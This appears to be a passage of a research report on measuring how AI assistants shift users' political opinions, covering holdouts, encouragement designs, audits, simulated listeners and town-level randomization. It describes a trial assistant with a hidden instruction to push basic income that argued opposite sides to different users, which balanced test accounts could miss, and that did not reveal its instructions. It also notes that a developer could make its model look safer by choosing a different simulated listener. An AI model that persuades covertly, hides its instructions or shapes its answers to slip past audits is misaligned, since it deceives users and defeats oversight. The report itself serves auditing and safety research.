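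The crossed panel mostly avoids this problem because researchers can tell participants at the start that the assistant will be instructed to argue a side, which leaves little to reveal later. If the persuasion is covert, researchers should debrief participants right after the main survey, even though this prevents them from measuring long-term persistence. They should also debrief people who quit early, as Akbulut and colleagues did in the five-day trial, where participants could also ask to have their data deleted.

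### Holding a feature back from real users

A company can randomly withhold a feature from some of its users and survey both groups. This measures the combined effect of how often the feature matters, how strongly it affects people and how long the effect lasts, without paying anyone to have a conversation. It works only for features that the company can switch off, such as memory, a new model, or an instruction to present both sides of political questions. It can't measure the effect of a persuasion campaign unless the company is already running one.

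The main precedent is a set of experiments that Meta and outside academics ran during the 2020 US election. One of them, a study of political advertising by Allcott and colleagues, included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. In the Facebook experiment, one group saw no political ads, and another had only those targeted with data supplied by the advertiser, such as customer lists, removed. These made up 62% of the political ads that the control group saw. Removing them would have cut the average from 23 political ads a week to about 9, but other political ads filled some of the gaps, so it fell to 10.

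Likewise, an assistant without memory can still respond to what people say in the current conversation, so a memory holdout would measure only what stored memory adds.

A holdout needs a very large sample because it measures the average effect across all users. Suppose a company wants to detect a change of half a percentage point (0.01 SD) in support for a policy on which users are evenly split. If one earlier rating explains half the variation, the company needs about 78,400 answers in each group. With a 1% response rate, it has to invite about 7.8 million people per group. A large provider could do this, but few others could. Logging openings in both groups, as in ghost ads, would reduce the number needed.

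Outside researchers depend on the company for access. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) states that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence." They had the final say over the analysis plans and the text, and Meta couldn't block publication. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor who observed the project for three years, considers the studies rigorous and trustworthy but calls the arrangement "independence by permission." In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner lists several limits on it:

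- Meta paid for the research, although the academics took no money from the company.
- The academics could check the code but did not have the raw data on individual users.
- Meta could refuse a request on legal or privacy grounds, and it did not let them invent new versions of the feed to test.
- Meta's staff recommended finishing first the papers that they thought least likely to find large effects.

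One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or reluctance to share. The experiments were also quicker to analyze, which was an innocent reason to publish them first.

One of the experiments gave some users a chronological feed while the control group kept Facebook's usual algorithm. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the usual algorithm around the election, partly to reduce misinformation. The original study found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data and another definition of untrustworthy, Bagchi and colleagues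 found that untrustworthy content's share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% during the period of the changes. Much of the algorithm's apparent advantage may therefore have come from temporary measures.

The random assignment was still sound, and the comparison was fair for those months, but it didn't describe the algorithm people use at other times. Munger (2025), in *What Did We Learn About Political Communication from the Meta2020 Partnership?*, sees a tension in the whole project between precise estimates and knowledge that applies more broadly. This problem would be worse for AI companies because they replace their models every few months. At a minimum, a company should record every change to the model and its instructions during a holdout and give outside researchers the list.

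### Encouraging people to use an assistant

Researchers without a company's cooperation can't switch a feature on or off, but they can make people more likely to use it. They might give a random half of their participants a free subscription to an assistant, or recruit people who already use one and show a random half how to turn on its memory. Dividing the difference in average opinion between the two halves by the difference in their rates of use then gives the average effect on people who used the assistant, or its memory, because of the encouragement.

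Randomly encouraging people to use an AI costs little per person but requires many participants. Suppose a free subscription raises regular use from 40% to 60%, and regular use moves opinion by 0.10 SD. The groups would then differ by only 0.02 SD, and detecting that difference would take 19,600 people per group if earlier ratings explain half the variation. If researchers could control everyone's use, 784 per group would be enough. Similarly, if a reminder led only one person in ten to turn memory on, the study would need 100 times as many people as one in which researchers switched memory on directly.

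Another of Meta's experiments tested the effect of removing exposure. According to *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, a news article from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, about 19,900 Facebook users and 15,600 Instagram users agreed to leave their platform before the 2020 election. A quarter left for six weeks, and the rest, who served as the control group, left for one. Because both groups had agreed to leave, the study compared people who were equally willing to do so.

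An encouragement study has to define what counts as persuasion before it starts, because an ordinary assistant isn't assigned a side to argue. Researchers could first ask the assistant many policy questions to find which way its answers lean, then test whether people encouraged to use it move in that direction. The result would be misleading if the encouragement changed opinions other than through use of the assistant. For example, a free subscription might make people grateful to an AI company and so more favorable to the policies it supports. The result would also be misleading if people in the control group used another assistant with the same lean.

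### Counting openings and auditing answers

A provider can measure reach and frequency without asking users their opinions. It can have a program label each conversation by subject and by whether the assistant took a side, then release only the totals. Large samples make these estimates precise. In Anthropic's sample of 250,000 conversations, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, with a margin of error of about 0.03 percentage points.

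Labeling errors affect the count more than chance does. If 0.5% of conversations are about elections and the labeling program wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, the count will be about twice the true figure. Velez and colleagues used a list of election terms and the names of candidates in their three states, and counted common surnames only when an election term appeared in the same message. They found that 1,501 of 202,521 conversations (0.74%) were about the midterms.

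A provider should also count people, since 1,000 conversations could come from 1,000 users or from 50. This requires linking each person's conversations, which is more intrusive than counting conversations separately. The provider could link them internally and publish only how many users fall into broad groups, such as those with none, one, two to five, or more than five conversations.

Outsiders who regularly send an assistant the same prompts can also use longer conversations, as *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) shows. It simulated 6,000 conversations about 40 Reddit posts asking for information or advice, using five models, 15 styles of user response and two sets of instructions for the AI. The simulated user and the assistant had separate prompts so that neither could see the other's instructions. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses the same simulated user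 for every model it tests, so that differences in the results come from the models.

The hidden instruction in the eight-week trial would have been easy to find with suitable prompts. The assistant brought up basic income in roughly a quarter of the replayed conversations, so an auditor who sent 100 similar messages would have seen about 25 unrequested mentions. Asking the assistant about its instructions would have been less useful, because DeepSeek V3.2 did not reveal them in the researchers' tests.

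But an auditor looking for a political lean could have missed it. The assistant argued against basic income with supporters and for it with opponents, so its arguments would have roughly canceled out across a balanced set of test accounts. Auditors therefore need to compare what the assistant tells accounts with different stated views. Accounts with months of history would be better still, since an assistant with a memory may treat an old user differently from a new one. Audits cost little, but they show only what the assistant says. Measuring its effect on opinions requires experiments with people.

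### Simulated listeners

A developer can test thousands of arguments in an afternoon by having one model try to persuade another that plays a human listener. The results are useful only if the simulated listener reacts as people do.

Language models are fairly good at predicting which treatments work best on average. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues), GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real results, even for studies published after its training data ended, and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. Correlations were lower in a second set of 606 effects from very large studies. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting outcomes across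 276 field experiments, but lower accuracy on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms.

The predicted effect sizes are much less reliable. According to Bickley, an economist who reviewed the study, GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A developer who used these predictions to plan an experiment would recruit only a quarter of the people needed. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in three foreign-policy experiments, where simulated participants moved in the right direction but not always by the right amount. The paper recommends using simulation to choose which treatments to test on people.

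Predicting how one person will react is harder. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on replies from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, half of which had changed the original poster's mind. The best model, GPT-5.5, judged about 59% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. People responded better to replies that introduced new material, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. The models' answers matched each other much more than they matched people's, so averaging them would not remove the error.

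Giving a model more information about the person doesn't solve this. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models built to imitate particular people gave answers that correlated with those people's own at only 0.20 on average. Training on experimental data may help more. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, by Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, training on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments made predictions for new studies 36% more aligned with people's answers.

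Simulated listeners also need to change their beliefs over a conversation the way people do. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tracked how people rated their belief after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their ratings, while the others shifted a lot early on and then partly reverted. Ordinary simulated listeners didn't follow this pattern, and even a naive persuader moved them 7.6 points. The researchers then built a listener that tracks several related beliefs and updates them after each message, and the naive persuader failed to move it in the intended direction. The choice of listener also changed which AI models seemed most persuasive, so a developer could make its model look safer by changing the simulated listener. The new listener scored 81 out of 100 for resembling a human, compared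 with 80 for real people, but another language model assigned these scores.

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, suggest using predictions to make human experiments more precise instead of replacing them. The benefit depends on how much the predictions add to what researchers already know. A prediction that correlates at 0.20 with people's answers explains 4% of the variation, so it would reduce the required sample by 4% at most. One earlier rating from the person can cut it in half.

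Long-term change is the hardest to validate because there is almost no human data to compare a simulation with. The studies above mostly measured people in single sessions, and no experiment has randomized how many persuasive conversations people have over several months. Small errors in a simulation also add up. If 80% of an effect survived each week in people but 90% survived in a simulated listener, the two would look similar after one week. With weekly conversations that each added the same amount, the total effect would level off at five times the effect of one conversation in people and at ten times in the simulation. Simulated listeners also don't get bored, cancel subscriptions or hear opposing views from neighbors unless they are programmed to.

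### Randomizing whole communities

The designs above compare individuals, so they understate the effect if users repeat the assistant's arguments to friends in the control group. Researchers can avoid most of this bias by randomizing whole towns, much as the Texas governor's campaign randomized television advertising across parts of the state.

People in the same town tend to have similar opinions, so surveying more of them adds less information than surveying the same number of people across the country. The required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

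design effect = 1 + (people surveyed per town − 1) × ρ

ρ is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between towns rather than within them. Suppose ρ is 0.02 and researchers survey 100 people in each of 200 towns. The design effect is 2.98, so the 20,000 answers give about as much precision as 6,700 independent ones. If earlier ratings explain half the variation both within and between towns, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.048 SD. Surveying 1,000 people per town would lower it only to 0.041, while surveying 100 people in each of 400 towns would lower it to 0.034.

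Researchers can also measure how much persuasion spreads from person to person by giving the persuasive version to half the users in some towns and the ordinary version to everyone else. The difference between users of the ordinary version in the two groups of towns measures the influence that reached them through other people.

Towns are a poor unit if people mostly discuss politics with friends online. Consent is a bigger obstacle, because the study also measures people who never signed up for it. A study that tried to shift a whole town's opinion before a referendum would be hard to defend even if every user had agreed to take part. The design is more acceptable when the treatment makes the AI less one-sided, for example by instructing it to give both sides of an argument.

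### Before and after a release

Before releasing a model, a developer could use simulated listeners to pick the most persuasive instructions, then test them on people in single conversations and compare the results with those of the previous model. At the same time, the developer could run the four-cell panel, with one or 12 arguments and memory on or off. Audits using test accounts with different political views would show whether the model takes sides without being asked. After the release, the developer would repeat the audits every month, publish how many users heard a one-sided argument, and turn off memory for a random group of users who agreed to take part in research.

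An assistant that starts to raise one side of an issue unprompted, or takes different sides with different users, should cause concern whatever the effect on opinions, because it may have a hidden instruction or a fault in its training. In the panel, the warning sign would be an effect that fades slowly and is much larger after 12 arguments than after one, especially if memory increases it. Single-exposure tests would then seriously understate what the model can do.

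For the effect on all users, the developer should set a limit in advance and treat the result as concerning unless the evidence rules out a larger effect. Suppose the limit is a shift of half a percentage point on any political issue, which would change the gap between the two sides by a full point. If 2% of users hear a one-sided argument that moves them 21 points, and 40% of that effect lasts, the average shift across all users is about 0.17 points. But the labeling program may have missed half the arguments, which would raise the share of users to 4%. The effect could also be as high as 25 points, and 57% of it might last. The average shift would then be 0.57 points, above the limit. All three estimates are unlikely to be too low, but the possibility would give the developer reason to run a holdout large enough to detect a half-point shift. A survey of 1,000 users per group would be too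 small, because its minimum detectable effect is about 4.4 points.
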